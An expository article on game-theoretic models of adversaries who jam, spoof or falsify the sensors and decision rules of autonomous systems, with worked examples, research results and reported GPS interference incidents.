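# Game-theoretic models of adversaries who manipulate an autonomous system's sensors or rules

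## Why manipulation is modelled as a game

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a drone, a warehouse robot or an aircraft's autopilot, acts on its own reading of its surroundings. Engineers have long designed such machines to cope with sensors that fail, but it is harder to cope with somebody who wants the machine to go wrong. Researchers usually model this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what somebody else decides. Most of these models have two players. The *defender* is the autonomous system, or the designer who chooses how it will decide. The *attacker* manipulates what the system senses or the rule it follows, in pursuit of its own goal.

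Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity*, describe a robot as a combination of sensors that perceive the environment, computation that processes their output, and actuators that act on the result. Each action changes the robot's situation, the sensors take new readings, and the loop repeats. The central part of this loop is the *decision rule*, or policy, which maps the system's observations to its actions. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, divide the computation into perception, planning and control, and note that each stage uses the previous stage's output with little human oversight. A sticker on a road sign can therefore cause the system to mislabel the sign, then plan the wrong trajectory, then steer incorrectly.

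### Where an opponent can enter

The first thing an attacker can manipulate is the physical signal. *Jamming* drowns the signal in noise, so the sensor delivers no usable reading. *Spoofing* replaces it with a counterfeit, which makes the sensor deliver a false reading that looks normal. Satellite navigation is an easy target for both. Hunt (2026) explains in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that the signals are about as strong as a couple of light bulbs and weaken over more than 20,000 kilometres on their way down, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Cameras can be spoofed without a radio, as with the sticker on the road sign.

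An attacker with access to the machine's internal network can *edit the readings* on their way from the sensor to the decision rule. The rule then receives a false value even though the signal is genuine and the sensor works correctly. Many systems also act on information from others, so an attacker can send them *false reports*. Banik (2023), in *Adversarial Modeling in Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, considers a vehicle that exchanges messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment, where an attacker presents the vehicle with a trailer that does not exist.

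The last two openings concern the rule itself. Consider a transport robot that stops whenever its laser scanners detect something close ahead. Anyone who knows this can hold the robot in place by leaving a box in its path. The scanners report the truth and the robot does what its designers intended, yet the outcome serves the attacker, who is *exploiting a rule*. *Altering a rule* means changing what the robot does with a true report. Zhu and colleagues recount a demonstration of this on a real industrial robot, the MiR-100. Its wireless hotspot used a default password and gave access to every device inside the robot, among them the safety controller, which cuts power to the motors when an obstacle comes too near. The controller's own password was also the factory default. An attacker could download the safety program, make a small change that rendered the scanner inputs useless, and upload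 it again. The robot went on detecting obstacles and no longer stopped for them. It can carry 250 kilograms, and the same method could disable the emergency stop. (The manufacturer has since fixed the fault.)

When a system learns its rule through machine learning, an attacker can corrupt the rule even earlier by poisoning the training data, so the rule is wrong before the system makes its first decision. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list such poisoning among the threats to autonomous systems.

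### Attacks on record

Most documented cases involve satellite navigation. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reported jamming events were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reported GPS spoofing was 193% higher.

National counts are harder to interpret. A Council of the European Union document (2025) lists 2,732 cases in Poland for January 2025, 1,288 in Latvia, 1,185 in Lithuania and 1,085 in Estonia. Yet Latvia's air navigation service recorded 1,276 disturbances in the whole of 2025, according to LETA's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026). The Council's figures are counts of distinct aircraft identifiers per month, and the Latvian service evidently counts something else. The service's annual count rose from 26 in 2022 to 1,276 in 2025. It then recorded 848 disturbances in the first ten months of 2026, 27.7%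 fewer than in the same months of 2025. In Finland, the monthly rate rose by about 50%. According to Hunt, the Finnish transport agency received 1,704 reports of GPS interference in 2025 and 421 in January and February 2026 alone.

A false position in an aircraft may cause the ground-proximity system to order a pull-up at a safe altitude, and it also affects the clocks, weather radar and map display. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) describes air traffic controllers seeing uncoordinated climbs and aircraft straying from their routes, and it assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future. Repeated false warnings can also make crews less likely to heed real ones. Some pilots now switch off terrain alarms to silence them, and the US Federal Aviation Administration, in a report that Hunt cites,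 warns that crews who lose trust in these systems may not easily regain it.

GPS interference can contribute to a crash without being its main cause. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny and failed twice to land in fog. It turned back, lost its primary controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Benoit Figuet, an interference researcher interviewed by Hunt, does not think GPS interference was the primary cause, but he thinks it kept the crew from landing where they were supposed to.

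GPS interference has also affected ships. Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reports that a cargo ship's GPS did not work properly for a whole day in July 2026, between Gdańsk and Gotland. The autopilot stopped working, and the crew steered by hand with a magnetic compass. The Swedish Maritime Administration advises ships in the Baltic to keep at least two independent ways to determine their position. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea. The day before, according to gCaptain, a British maritime security office had received several corroborating reports of GPS interference in the area. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that independent analysts blame spoofing for the grounding, though the shipping company has not confirmed it.

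Who is responsible is often less clear than what happened. Officials are firm about the source of interference across the Baltic as a whole. The Council document calls it a systematic and deliberate action by Russia and Belarus, and the Latvian Civil Aviation Agency says that a joint analysis with five neighbouring states located the sources in Russia. Single incidents are harder to attribute. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that when jamming reached Stockholm in November 2026, a Danish naval officer pointed to Russia and an analyst pointed to a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off, though both could be right. The most famous case is also disputed. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) cites Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 drone in 2011 as the result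 of sensor spoofing, which is the Iranian account. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence is not enough to establish which account is correct.

An attacker's motive matters as much as their identity. Most of this interference is aimed at drones and missiles and affects airliners unintentionally. Modelling the jammer as trying to disrupt the airliner is therefore a worst-case assumption.

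### Why an attacker is not noise

Engineers have good methods for handling sensors that err at random. They estimate how often each sensor fails and how large its errors are, then average the readings, giving more weight to the better sensors. Random errors tend to cancel, and last year's failure rate is a fair guide to next year's.

All of this assumes that the errors do not depend on the defence, but an attacker adapts them to it. If the system averages its sensors, the attacker pushes all the readings it controls in the same direction so that its errors do not cancel out. If the system trusts one sensor more than the others, the attacker targets that one. If the system raises an alarm when deviations exceed a threshold, the attacker stays just below it. Past attacks are also a poor guide, since they show what worked against the old defence. The situation is a game because the attacker's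 best choice depends on the decision rule, and the designer has to choose the rule by considering what the attacker would want to do against it.

Zhu and colleagues consider a perfectly secure design either too expensive or practically impossible. Modelling manipulation as a game instead gives the best defence that the system's resources allow against an attacker with stated abilities.

### The parts of a model

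Zhu and colleagues name three elements of the simplest kind of game: the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. A model of attacks on sensors and rules must also state what each player knows when it acts, the order in which the players move, and what limits the attacker faces. These limits deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because every useful result depends on some limit being realistic. If an attacker can falsify everything without expending resources or leaving a trace, the defender has nothing to reason from.

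The jamming game of Udupa and colleagues has all six parts. The players are an autonomous agent that must reach one of a set of goal states and an attacker who wants to prevent it. At each step, the agent chooses a movement and a set of sensors to query, then moves, with some randomness in where it ends up. The attacker observes the agent's true state and the query before choosing which sensors to jam. The agent receives readings only from the queried sensors that the attacker did not jam. Its payoff depends only on whether it reaches a goal state. The attacker is limited in three ways. It can jam only some of the sensors, it does not at first know that one particular sensor exists, and it needs time before it can jam that sensor once the agent has used it. Because the attacker is mistaken about which game it is playing, the model is called a hypergame.

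Small changes in these parts produce different games. Banik analyses a defender and an attacker under several information structures. He also analyses a variant in which the second party is hostile only with some probability and otherwise harmless, as another driver usually is. In a signalling game, one side knows the truth and sends a message, and the other must decide whether to believe it.

### A worked example

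Suppose a vehicle has a camera and a GPS receiver, and has time to check only one of them before it acts. An attacker can falsify one of them. If the vehicle checks the falsified sensor, it always detects the attack and loses nothing. Otherwise, it loses 4 if the attack is on the camera and 6 if it is on the GPS. If we assume that the attacker gains exactly what the vehicle loses, this is a *zero-sum game*, and a table of the vehicle's losses describes it completely.

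| | Attacker falsifies the camera | Attacker falsifies the GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle checks the camera | 0 | 6 |
| Vehicle checks the GPS | 4 | 0 |

Suppose there is no attacker and one sensor fails at random each time, with the camera and the GPS equally likely to fail. Always checking the camera then gives an average loss of 3 (half of 6), while always checking the GPS gives an average loss of 2 (half of 4), so the vehicle should always check the GPS.

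This rule is a mistake against an attacker. Once the attacker notices it, they will always target the camera, and the loss is 4 each time. If the vehicle switches to always checking the camera, the attacker will target the GPS, and the loss is 6. Whatever fixed choices the two players make, one of them will want to change.

The way out is a *mixed strategy*, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Let the vehicle check the camera with probability p. An attack on the camera succeeds when the vehicle is checking the GPS, so it costs 4(1 − p) on average. An attack on the GPS succeeds when the vehicle is checking the camera, and costs 6p. The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the vehicle wants the larger of the two to be as small as possible. As p rises the first falls and the second grows, and the best point is where they meet:

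4(1 − p) = 6p, which gives p = 0.4.

Checking the camera 40% of the time and the GPS 60% keeps the expected loss at 2.4, whichever sensor the attacker chooses. Any other mix lets the attacker cause a larger expected loss. With an even split, for example, the expected loss is 3 if the attacker targets the GPS.

The attacker can reason in the same way. If it falsifies the camera with probability q, the vehicle loses 6(1 − q) on average when it checks the camera and 4q when it checks the GPS. Both losses equal 2.4 when q = 0.6, so attacking the camera 60% of the time guarantees an average loss of 2.4 whatever the vehicle does.

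The two mixes form a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a zero-sum game this is also called a *saddle point*, and the payoff that each side can guarantee there is the *value* of the game, which is 2.4 in this case. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value if the players may randomise.

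The attacker targets the less valuable sensor more often because the vehicle guards the other one more closely. A designer who mistook the resulting record of attacks for a failure rate might conclude that the camera is the weak point, move more of the checks to it, and leave the GPS more exposed. In general, if an undetected attack causes a loss of a on the camera and b on the GPS, the vehicle checks the camera with probability a/(a + b), the attacker strikes it with probability b/(a + b), and the value of the game is ab/(a + b). Doubling the loss from a GPS attack to 12 raises the value only to 3, because the vehicle shifts its checks towards the GPS and inspects the camera only a quarter of the time.

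These numbers assume that checks never fail. If a check catches only 80% of attacks on the sensor it examines, the same calculation has the vehicle check the camera 35% of the time, with an expected loss of 2.88. The defender's guarantee does not depend on the game being zero-sum, because both kinds of attack cause an expected loss of 2.4 under the vehicle's 40:60 mix. It holds even if the attacker is a jammer targeting someone else's drone, though the prediction that attacks will divide 60:40 then fails.

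So far neither player has moved first. In practice, a designer often fixes the decision rule and builds it into thousands of machines, which attackers can then study. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. In the checking game, the vehicle loses nothing by going first. Even if it published the 40:60 mix, the attacker still could not take more than 2.4 on average. But if the attacker could see, before each attack, which sensor the vehicle was about to check, every attack would succeed, and the vehicle could do no better than always check the GPS and lose 4 each time.

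## One decision from several sensors, some of them falsified

In the checking game, the vehicle could inspect one sensor and find out for certain whether the attacker had falsified it. An autonomous system often cannot do this and must act on several readings, some of which may be false. Hespanha, in *Sensor Manipulation Games in Cyber Security*, models the simplest case, in which the system must answer one yes-or-no question. His examples come from computer security, such as whether to lock out a user, but the question could also be whether there is an obstacle ahead.

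### The measurement manipulation game

Each of N sensors reports yes or no. Each genuine reading is wrong with the same probability p_err, independently of the others. With probability p_att, an attacker has taken over M of the sensors and can choose what they report. The attacker knows the true answer but not the readings of the other sensors. The defender tries to minimize the probability of a wrong answer and the attacker tries to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum.

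The defender does not know which sensors are false, and all of them are equally reliable, so only the number of yes reports matters. (The model leaves out the detectors that some systems use to flag single suspicious messages.) A decision rule assigns an answer to each total from 0 to N, so there are 2^(N+1) rules. The attacker chooses how many of its M sensors will report no if the truth is yes, and how many if the truth is no, which gives (M+1)² strategies. With five sensors, two of them falsified, the game is a table with 64 rows and 9 columns, and with 30 sensors the table has more than two billion rows.

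Most of these rows are *dominated* strategies, which the players can ignore because another strategy does at least as well whatever the opponent does. One example is the rule that always contradicts the majority. With five sensors that err 1% of the time, one of them falsified, this rule is wrong more than 99.9% of the time against every possible attack, while the majority rule is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

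After such eliminations, Hespanha finds an equilibrium in which each player mixes only two strategies. The attacker sometimes makes all M of its sensors report the opposite of the truth and sometimes makes them all report the truth. The defender sometimes follows the majority and sometimes uses what Hespanha calls the *no-consensus rule*, which follows the majority unless all the sensors agree, in which case it gives the opposite answer. The result holds when yes and no are equally likely beforehand, N is odd and the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors, with some further limits on p_err and p_att. Vamvoudakis, Hespanha and colleagues (2014), who first derived the formula, say it applies to fewer than roughly 2/p_err sensors, or about 200 if each errs 1% of the time.

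### Why a unanimous report can be suspicious

If the defender knows that there is an attack and that the attacker always lies, a unanimous yes from the sensors should lead it to answer no. If the truth were yes, the falsified sensors would report no. A unanimous yes therefore means that the truth is no and that every genuine sensor has made a mistake.

The attacker can exploit a defender who always distrusts unanimous reports. If the sensors the attacker controls report the truth, all the reports will usually agree and be correct, and the defender will reject them. So the attacker has a reason to tell the truth occasionally, and the defender has a reason to distrust unanimity only some of the time.

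A small example shows how the two mixes arise. It has three sensors, each wrong 30% of the time, and the attacker has certainly falsified one of them. The table gives the probability of a wrong answer.

| | Attacker lies | Attacker reports the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| No-consensus rule | 0.42 | 0.58 |

When the attacker lies, the majority rule is right only if both genuine sensors are right, which happens 49% of the time. The no-consensus rule is also right when both are wrong (9%), because all three reports then agree. When the attacker reports the truth, the majority rule fails only if both genuine sensors are wrong, but the no-consensus rule also fails when both are right. If the defender uses the no-consensus rule with probability q, its two possible losses are equal when

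0.51 − 0.09q = 0.09 + 0.49q, which gives q ≈ 0.72.

The attacker tells the truth about 16% of the time, and the defender is wrong 44.5% of the time. If the defender always followed the majority, the attacker could raise the error rate to 51%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

With good sensors, the defender almost never has a reason to distrust unanimity. Suppose again that the attacker always lies when it is present. Contradicting a unanimous report then pays only if

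p_att × p_err^(N−M) > (1 − p_att) × [(1 − p_err)^N − p_err^N].

The left side is the probability that there is an attack and every genuine sensor is wrong. The right side is the probability that there is no attack and all the sensors are right, minus the probability that there is no attack and all of them are wrong. With five sensors that err 1% of the time and one falsified, the condition holds only if the defender puts the chance of *no* attack below about one in a hundred million. Even if an attack is certain, the equilibrium uses the no-consensus rule in only 0.06% of decisions, and it prevents less than one error per hundred billion decisions compared with always following the majority. A designer with good sensors can therefore use the majority rule.

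Nobody knows the true probability of an attack, p_att, but Hespanha points out that the defender needs to know only whether it is above or below the threshold, and for good sensors it is almost always below. The rule keeps its guarantee even if the attacker does something other than mix these two strategies.

### Each falsified sensor costs two

How much damage can the attacker do against the majority rule? A wrong answer needs (N+1)/2 wrong reports. The attacker supplies M of them, so the genuine sensors have to supply only (N+1)/2 − M by mistake. When p_err is small, the probability of an error therefore scales as

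p_err^((N+1−2M)/2).

The exponent is the same as it would be with N − 2M sensors and no attacker. Each falsified sensor is thus equivalent to losing two sensors, because the system loses one correct report and needs another to offset the wrong one.

If five sensors each have p_err = 0.01 and none is attacked, the majority is wrong only when at least three err, which has a probability of about 0.00001. If the attacker falsifies one sensor, two errors among the other four are enough, and the probability rises to about 0.0006. With two falsified sensors, one error among the remaining three is enough, and the probability is about 0.03. This is worse than relying on a single untampered sensor, which would be wrong with probability 0.01. The exponent of p_err is 1 in both cases, but any of the three genuine sensors can make the one error the attacker needs.

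Rare attacks can therefore account for most of the errors. If an attacker falsifies one of the five sensors in one decision out of fifty, those decisions produce more than half of the wrong answers. Tests without an adversary would miss these errors.

If an attacker can manipulate at least half of the sensors, the detector with the best worst-case performance ignores all the measurements and relies on what the defender believed beforehand. Mo, Hespanha and Sinopoli (2014) prove this in *Resilient Detection in the Presence of Integrity Attacks* for an attacker who knows the truth and every measurement. With three of six sensors falsified, for example, the attacker can often make the reports split three to three whatever the truth is. In *Secure Estimation in the Presence of Integrity Attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli also find a limit at half of the sensors when the defender has to estimate a number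 instead of answering yes or no.

When there are too many sensors for the exact formula, Hespanha gives a *threshold rule*, which answers yes if the number of yes reports reaches a fixed level z* and no otherwise. Neither player needs to randomise, and the attacker simply lies. The rule is not quite optimal, but the bound on its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(N − M). If yes and no are equally likely and the sensors never err, z* is N/2, which is the majority rule. If yes is more likely beforehand, z* falls, because the defender needs less evidence to answer yes.

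Suppose 100 sensors err 10% of the time, and an attacker controls 20 of them. The average number of yes reports is 28 if the truth is no (20 false reports and 8 mistakes) and 72 if the truth is yes. A threshold of 50 separates these easily. But the gap narrows as the attacker gains sensors, and with 45 the attacker can make the two averages equal. Ordinary errors thus lower the number of falsified sensors the system can tolerate to somewhat less than half.

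### When the attacker chooses what the defender sees

In the *sensor reveal game*, the defender sees only one sensor, chosen by the attacker, and knows that its reading is genuine. *Sensor-Reveal Games* (Hespanha and Garagić) uses the example of illegal fishing. Ships broadcast their positions through the automatic identification system (AIS), and a fishing vessel's track looks different from a cargo ship's. A crew that fishes illegally can switch AIS off, which leaves the authorities with satellite images. But this looks suspicious and makes the ship harder for rescuers to find if it gets into trouble. A "sensor" in this model can be a combination of data, so satellite images with AIS can count as one sensor and satellite images without it as another.

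The attacker chooses whether to break the law and which sensor to reveal. The game is not zero-sum. The defender loses one amount for a false accusation and another for a missed offence. The attacker gains from the offence, is penalised if caught, takes a loss that depends on which sensor it reveals, and may benefit from a false accusation. Hespanha and Garagić solve the game separately for each sensor, and the attacker then reveals the one that gives it the best outcome.

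Suppose illegal fishing is worth 2 to the crew, the penalty is 4, false accusations have no effect on the crew's payoff, and the authorities regard the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. With AIS on, the data raise an alarm for 90% of illegal trips and 5% of legal ones. If the authorities acted on every alarm, the expected penalty for an illegal trip would be 3.6 and nobody would fish illegally. But then every alarm would be false, and the authorities would do better to ignore them. In equilibrium, they act on 56% of alarms, which makes the expected penalty 2, equal to the gain from fishing illegally, and about 5% of trips are illegal.

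Suppose the images raise an alarm for only 40% of illegal trips and 30% of legal ones when AIS is off. If the authorities accused only the vessels that triggered an alarm, the expected penalty for illegal fishing would now be only 1.6, so illegal fishing would be worthwhile. The authorities therefore accuse every vessel that triggers an alarm and one in six of those that don't. In equilibrium, a vessel that has switched AIS off has a 54% probability of fishing illegally.

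In both cases the crew expects to gain nothing from illegal fishing, because the authorities adjust their suspicion to the quality of the data. Hiding the better sensor therefore gains the crew nothing and makes the ship less safe, so the crew should leave AIS on. This conclusion depends on false accusations being worthless to the crew. An attacker who benefits from them, perhaps because they discredit the authorities, has a reason to reveal an unreliable sensor.

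To calculate this policy, the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs, but it seldom does. Hespanha and Garagić propose *fictitious play* as a substitute. For each sensor, the defender keeps a running average of how often attackers who revealed it broke the law, and chooses the best response to that average. This converges to the best response against any attacker with a fixed policy, and to a Nash equilibrium if both players learn this way. But the defender has to find out afterwards who was guilty.

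### Taking more readings

A system that is unsure can often wait for more data. *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (Li, Mo and Hao, 2019) studies a defender who receives a new reading from each of s sensors at every step and decides when to stop collecting data. An attacker controls c of the sensors throughout. Engineers call such sensors *Byzantine*, after a puzzle in which Byzantine generals must agree on a battle plan by messenger, though some may be traitors.

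Without an attacker, the standard method adds up the evidence from each reading, measured as the logarithm of how many times more probable the reading is if the answer is yes than if it is no. The defender stops when the total passes an upper or lower threshold. Li and colleagues measure performance by the limit of log(1/α)/D as α approaches zero, where α is the probability of error and D is the average number of steps. With s genuine sensors, the best possible performance is s × I, where I is the average evidence in one reading (the smaller of two Kullback–Leibler divergences).

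The attacker's best strategy is the *flip attack*. If the truth is no, the attacker makes the first c sensors produce readings as if it were yes. If the truth is yes, the attacker makes the last c sensors produce readings as if it were no. Either way, the first c sensors point to yes and the last c point to no. Only the s − 2c sensors in the middle behave differently in the two cases, so no decision rule can do better than (s − 2c) × I. Waiting gives the defender more evidence, but each falsified sensor still deprives the defender of two sensors' worth of evidence.

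A simple *voting rule* reaches this bound. The defender keeps a separate total for each sensor, counts a vote when that total crosses a threshold, and decides once s − c sensors have voted the same way. The genuine sensors alone can eventually supply that many correct votes, while a wrong decision requires at least s − 2c genuine sensors to err. Li and colleagues simulated ten sensors with up to four falsified, and the results support the formula. With four falsified sensors, the defender needs about five times as many steps as with none to reach the same very small error probability. For the normally distributed readings in this simulation, a test that fixes the number of readings in advance would need about four times as many as one that stops as soon as the evidence suffices.

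The flip attack works because the true answer never changes. If the system has to answer a series of different questions, a sensor that always lies repeatedly disagrees with the others, and the defender can learn to discount it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) therefore analyses games in which the attacker chooses how often to lie and the defender has to guess this rate. In a network of 20 sensors that each send four reports, there is an equilibrium in which neither player randomises when six or nine sensors are Byzantine. When eight are Byzantine, no such equilibrium exists, and both players have to randomise.

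### Estimating a changing state

A vehicle needs to know its position and speed, which change continuously, and not just the answer to a yes-or-no question. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study when a system can recover such a state exactly even if an attacker has replaced the readings of q sensors with arbitrary numbers. They assume that the system's motion follows known linear equations, that the sensors are otherwise perfect, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, since taking over a new one takes time.

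Their condition is that any two different states must produce different readings, at some point in time, on more than 2q sensors. If two states differ on only 2q sensors, the attacker can falsify q of them to show what the wrong state would produce. The readings then fit either state with q falsified sensors, so no method can tell which state is the true one. The condition therefore requires q to be less than half the number of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all systems reach this limit, so a system with five sensors can usually tolerate attacks on two of them.

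"Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense here, and ordinary designs can be among the exceptions. Consider a car on a straight road with three position sensors and two speed sensors. An error in speed eventually shows up on all five, because a car with a different speed soon has a different position. But shifting the whole track by ten metres leaves the speed readings unchanged. Only the three position sensors can reveal the shift, so the car can tolerate one attacked sensor but not two. An attacker who controls two position sensors can shift both by ten metres, and the speed readings will still be consistent with the false positions, however many readings are taken.

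The condition guarantees only that the answer exists. The best method looks for the state that explains the readings with the fewest falsified sensors, but this is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. Fawzi and colleagues therefore minimise the total size of the discrepancies instead, which a computer can do quickly. Their method needs the stronger condition that no q sensors account for half or more of the total difference between any two states.

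### How far the assumptions hold

All the small error probabilities above hold only if the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose something such as fog makes all five sensors wrong at once in one decision out of a thousand. Even without an attack, the majority rule's error probability then rises from 0.00001 to about 0.001, and adding more sensors of the same kind would barely reduce it. Agreement among all five sensors also becomes weaker evidence, although the defender would still need to be about 99.9% sure of an attack before deciding against them. Hespanha leaves correlated sensors to further research. For a designer, this is probably the most serious gap, since sensors that share a location and a manufacturer are likely to fail together.

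Real sensors also differ in quality. If one sensor errs 0.1% of the time and two others err 10% of the time, the best rule without an attacker is to follow the good sensor and ignore the others. But an attacker who falsifies that sensor then controls every decision. Under the majority rule, the same attacker succeeds only 19% of the time, but the error rate without an attack rises from 0.1% to 1%. Which rule is better depends on how likely attacks are. *Secure Detection* (Ren and Mo, 2018) studies how to deploy sensors of unequal quality. The error rates may also be unknown, in which case the defender does not know the payoffs. *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (Bhargav, 2025) develops algorithms that learn the equilibrium strategies from the sensors' feedback in a related game.

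Every result also requires a limit on the number of falsified sensors. Li and colleagues show that if the defender has s sensors and prepares for c̄ falsified ones when the true number is c, the voting rule guarantees a performance of (s − c̄ − c) × I. With ten sensors and one falsified, preparing for one guarantees 8I, while preparing for four guarantees only 5I. Underestimating the number is more dangerous, because the genuine sensors are then too few to reach the required number of votes, and the attacker can stall the decision indefinitely by withholding the falsified sensors' votes.

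A defender should count how many sensors a single attack can reach. An aircraft with three GPS receivers, an inertial navigation system and a radio-beacon receiver has five sources for its position, but one spoofing transmitter can falsify three of them, which is a majority. Ships in the Baltic are advised to keep two independent means of finding their position. If an attacker falsifies one, the crew can see that the two disagree, but they would need a third to tell from the readings alone which is right.

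## Deciding whether to believe a message that may be spoofed

When a ship's GPS disagrees with its only other means of finding its position, the crew has no majority to follow. They have to judge how common false GPS signals are in the area and whether this one looks false. Game theorists model such decisions as *signalling games* between an informed sender and an uninformed receiver.

### The game step by step

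Consider a vehicle that picks up a GPS signal. The game has four steps.

1. Chance determines the sender's *type*, which is either a genuine satellite or a spoofer. The vehicle knows only the probability p of a spoofer, called the *prior*.
2. The sender knows its own type and chooses a *message*, which here is a signal that implies a position.
3. The vehicle receives the message but cannot observe the type. It uses the message to revise the probability of a spoofer, and the result is its *belief*.
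4. The vehicle uses the position or rejects it. Both players' payoffs depend on this action and on the sender's type.

The revision in the third step follows Bayes' rule. If a spoofer sends message m with probability s(m) and a satellite sends it with probability g(m), then

P(spoofer | m) = p × s(m) / [p × s(m) + (1 − p) × g(m)].

Suppose spoofers send 10% of all signals, and half of their signals are unusually strong, compared with a tenth of the genuine ones. A strong signal then comes from a spoofer with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09), or 36%. The probability is 6% for a signal of ordinary strength.

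A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* consists of a strategy for each player and, for every possible message, a belief the receiver would hold about the sender's type. Each type of sender must do as well as it can given how the receiver responds, and the receiver must do the same given its beliefs. These beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule, except after a message that no type ever sends. Bayes' rule would then divide zero by zero, so the definition allows any belief. This is one reason signalling games often have several equilibria.

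In a *separating* equilibrium, the two types send different messages, so the vehicle can infer the type from the message. This cannot last if the spoofer wants to be believed, because the vehicle would reject its distinctive signal and the spoofer would do better to copy the satellite. In a *pooling* equilibrium, both types send the same message, so the vehicle learns nothing and keeps its prior belief. In a *partly separating* equilibrium, the types send the same messages with different probabilities, as in the example of the strong signals. That example is an equilibrium only if strong and ordinary signals serve the spoofer equally well, since otherwise it would always send the better one.

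### Adding a detector

If a spoofed message perfectly copies a genuine one, the vehicle can rely only on its prior belief about whether the message is true. Copies usually have flaws, however, and *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that looks for them. A GPS receiver, for example, can check the phase of the carrier wave, which varies too little in some spoofed signals. The detector raises an alarm after a false message with probability β and after a true one with probability α. If α and β are equal, the alarm carries no information, and the game becomes *cheap talk*, in which lying carries no penalty and can't be detected. If β is 1 and α is 0, the detector catches every lie and raises no false alarms.

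Suppose a vehicle receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are spoofed. The detector flags 80% of the spoofed messages and 5% of the true ones.

| | Spoofed | True | Share spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

Believing a spoofed message causes a loss of 10 and rejecting a true one causes a loss of 1, so the vehicle should believe a message only if the probability that it is spoofed is below 1/11, or about 9%. Without the detector, that probability is 10% for every message, so the vehicle should reject them all, for a total loss of 900. Believing them all would bring the loss to 1,000. With the detector, the vehicle should believe the unflagged messages and reject the flagged ones. It then believes 20 spoofed messages and rejects 45 true ones, for a total loss of 245.

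The attacker can respond by making better copies. If the detector flags only a fraction f of the spoofed messages, 100(1 − f) get past it. Believing the unflagged messages then leads to a loss of 1,000(1 − f), while rejecting them leads to a loss of 855. These losses are equal when f is 14.5%. If f is lower, the vehicle should again reject every message, so the detector provides no benefit.

How good a spoofer wants its copies to be depends on its goal. If it wants to steer the vehicle off course, it does best when the detector flags just over 14.5% of its messages, because the vehicle then still believes about 85% of them. If the copies get any better, the vehicle stops believing GPS at all. A spoofer who only wants to deprive the vehicle of GPS has no reason to avoid this. This assumes the vehicle knows the flag rate. A vehicle that wrongly relies on the old figure of 80% will keep believing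 unflagged messages. The detector flags perfect copies only as often as true messages, 5% of the time, so the vehicle then believes 95 spoofed messages and rejects 45 true ones. Its total loss is 995, compared with 900 for rejecting everything.

### When the prior should decide alone

The original detector's flag affects the vehicle's decision only if between 0.6% and 32% of messages are spoofed. Below that range, even a flagged message is safe enough to believe, and above it, even an unflagged message is too risky to believe.

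Pawlick and colleagues find a similar pattern in a game where both types of sender want the receiver to guess wrong. Their example is a computer network with *honeypots*, decoy machines that the owner sets up to catch intruders. The owner is the sender and the intruder is the receiver. Real machines normally look busy and honeypots look idle, but the owner can disguise either kind as the other. The intruder wants to attack real machines and withdraw from honeypots. It notices 90% of disguises but also gets a false alarm from 30% of undisguised machines. With the payoffs in the example, the game has five regimes.

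| Share of honeypots | What the owner does | What the intruder does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Makes all machines look alike, either busy or idle | Always attacks |
| 9–19% | Makes all machines look busy | Always attacks |
| 19–67% | Disguises some machines of each kind | Uses both appearance and alarm |
| 67–83% | Makes all machines look idle | Always withdraws |
| Above 83% | Makes all machines look alike, either busy or idle | Always withdraws |

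The intruder uses its detector only in the middle regime. When 15% of the machines are honeypots, for instance, about a third of the machines that set off the detector are honeypots, so the intruder ignores the alarm because attacking is still worth the risk.

In the middle regime, the owner cannot make all machines look alike in equilibrium, because the intruder would then follow the alarm and the owner could gain by changing the appearance of one kind of machine. The equilibrium is therefore partly separating. When 28% of the machines are honeypots, the owner disguises about 53% of the honeypots and 9% of the real machines. The intruder believes what it sees if there is no alarm, and disbelieves it 83% of the time if there is one. This response makes disguise and honesty equally good for the owner, and gives the intruder the same expected payoff whatever strategy the owner plays.

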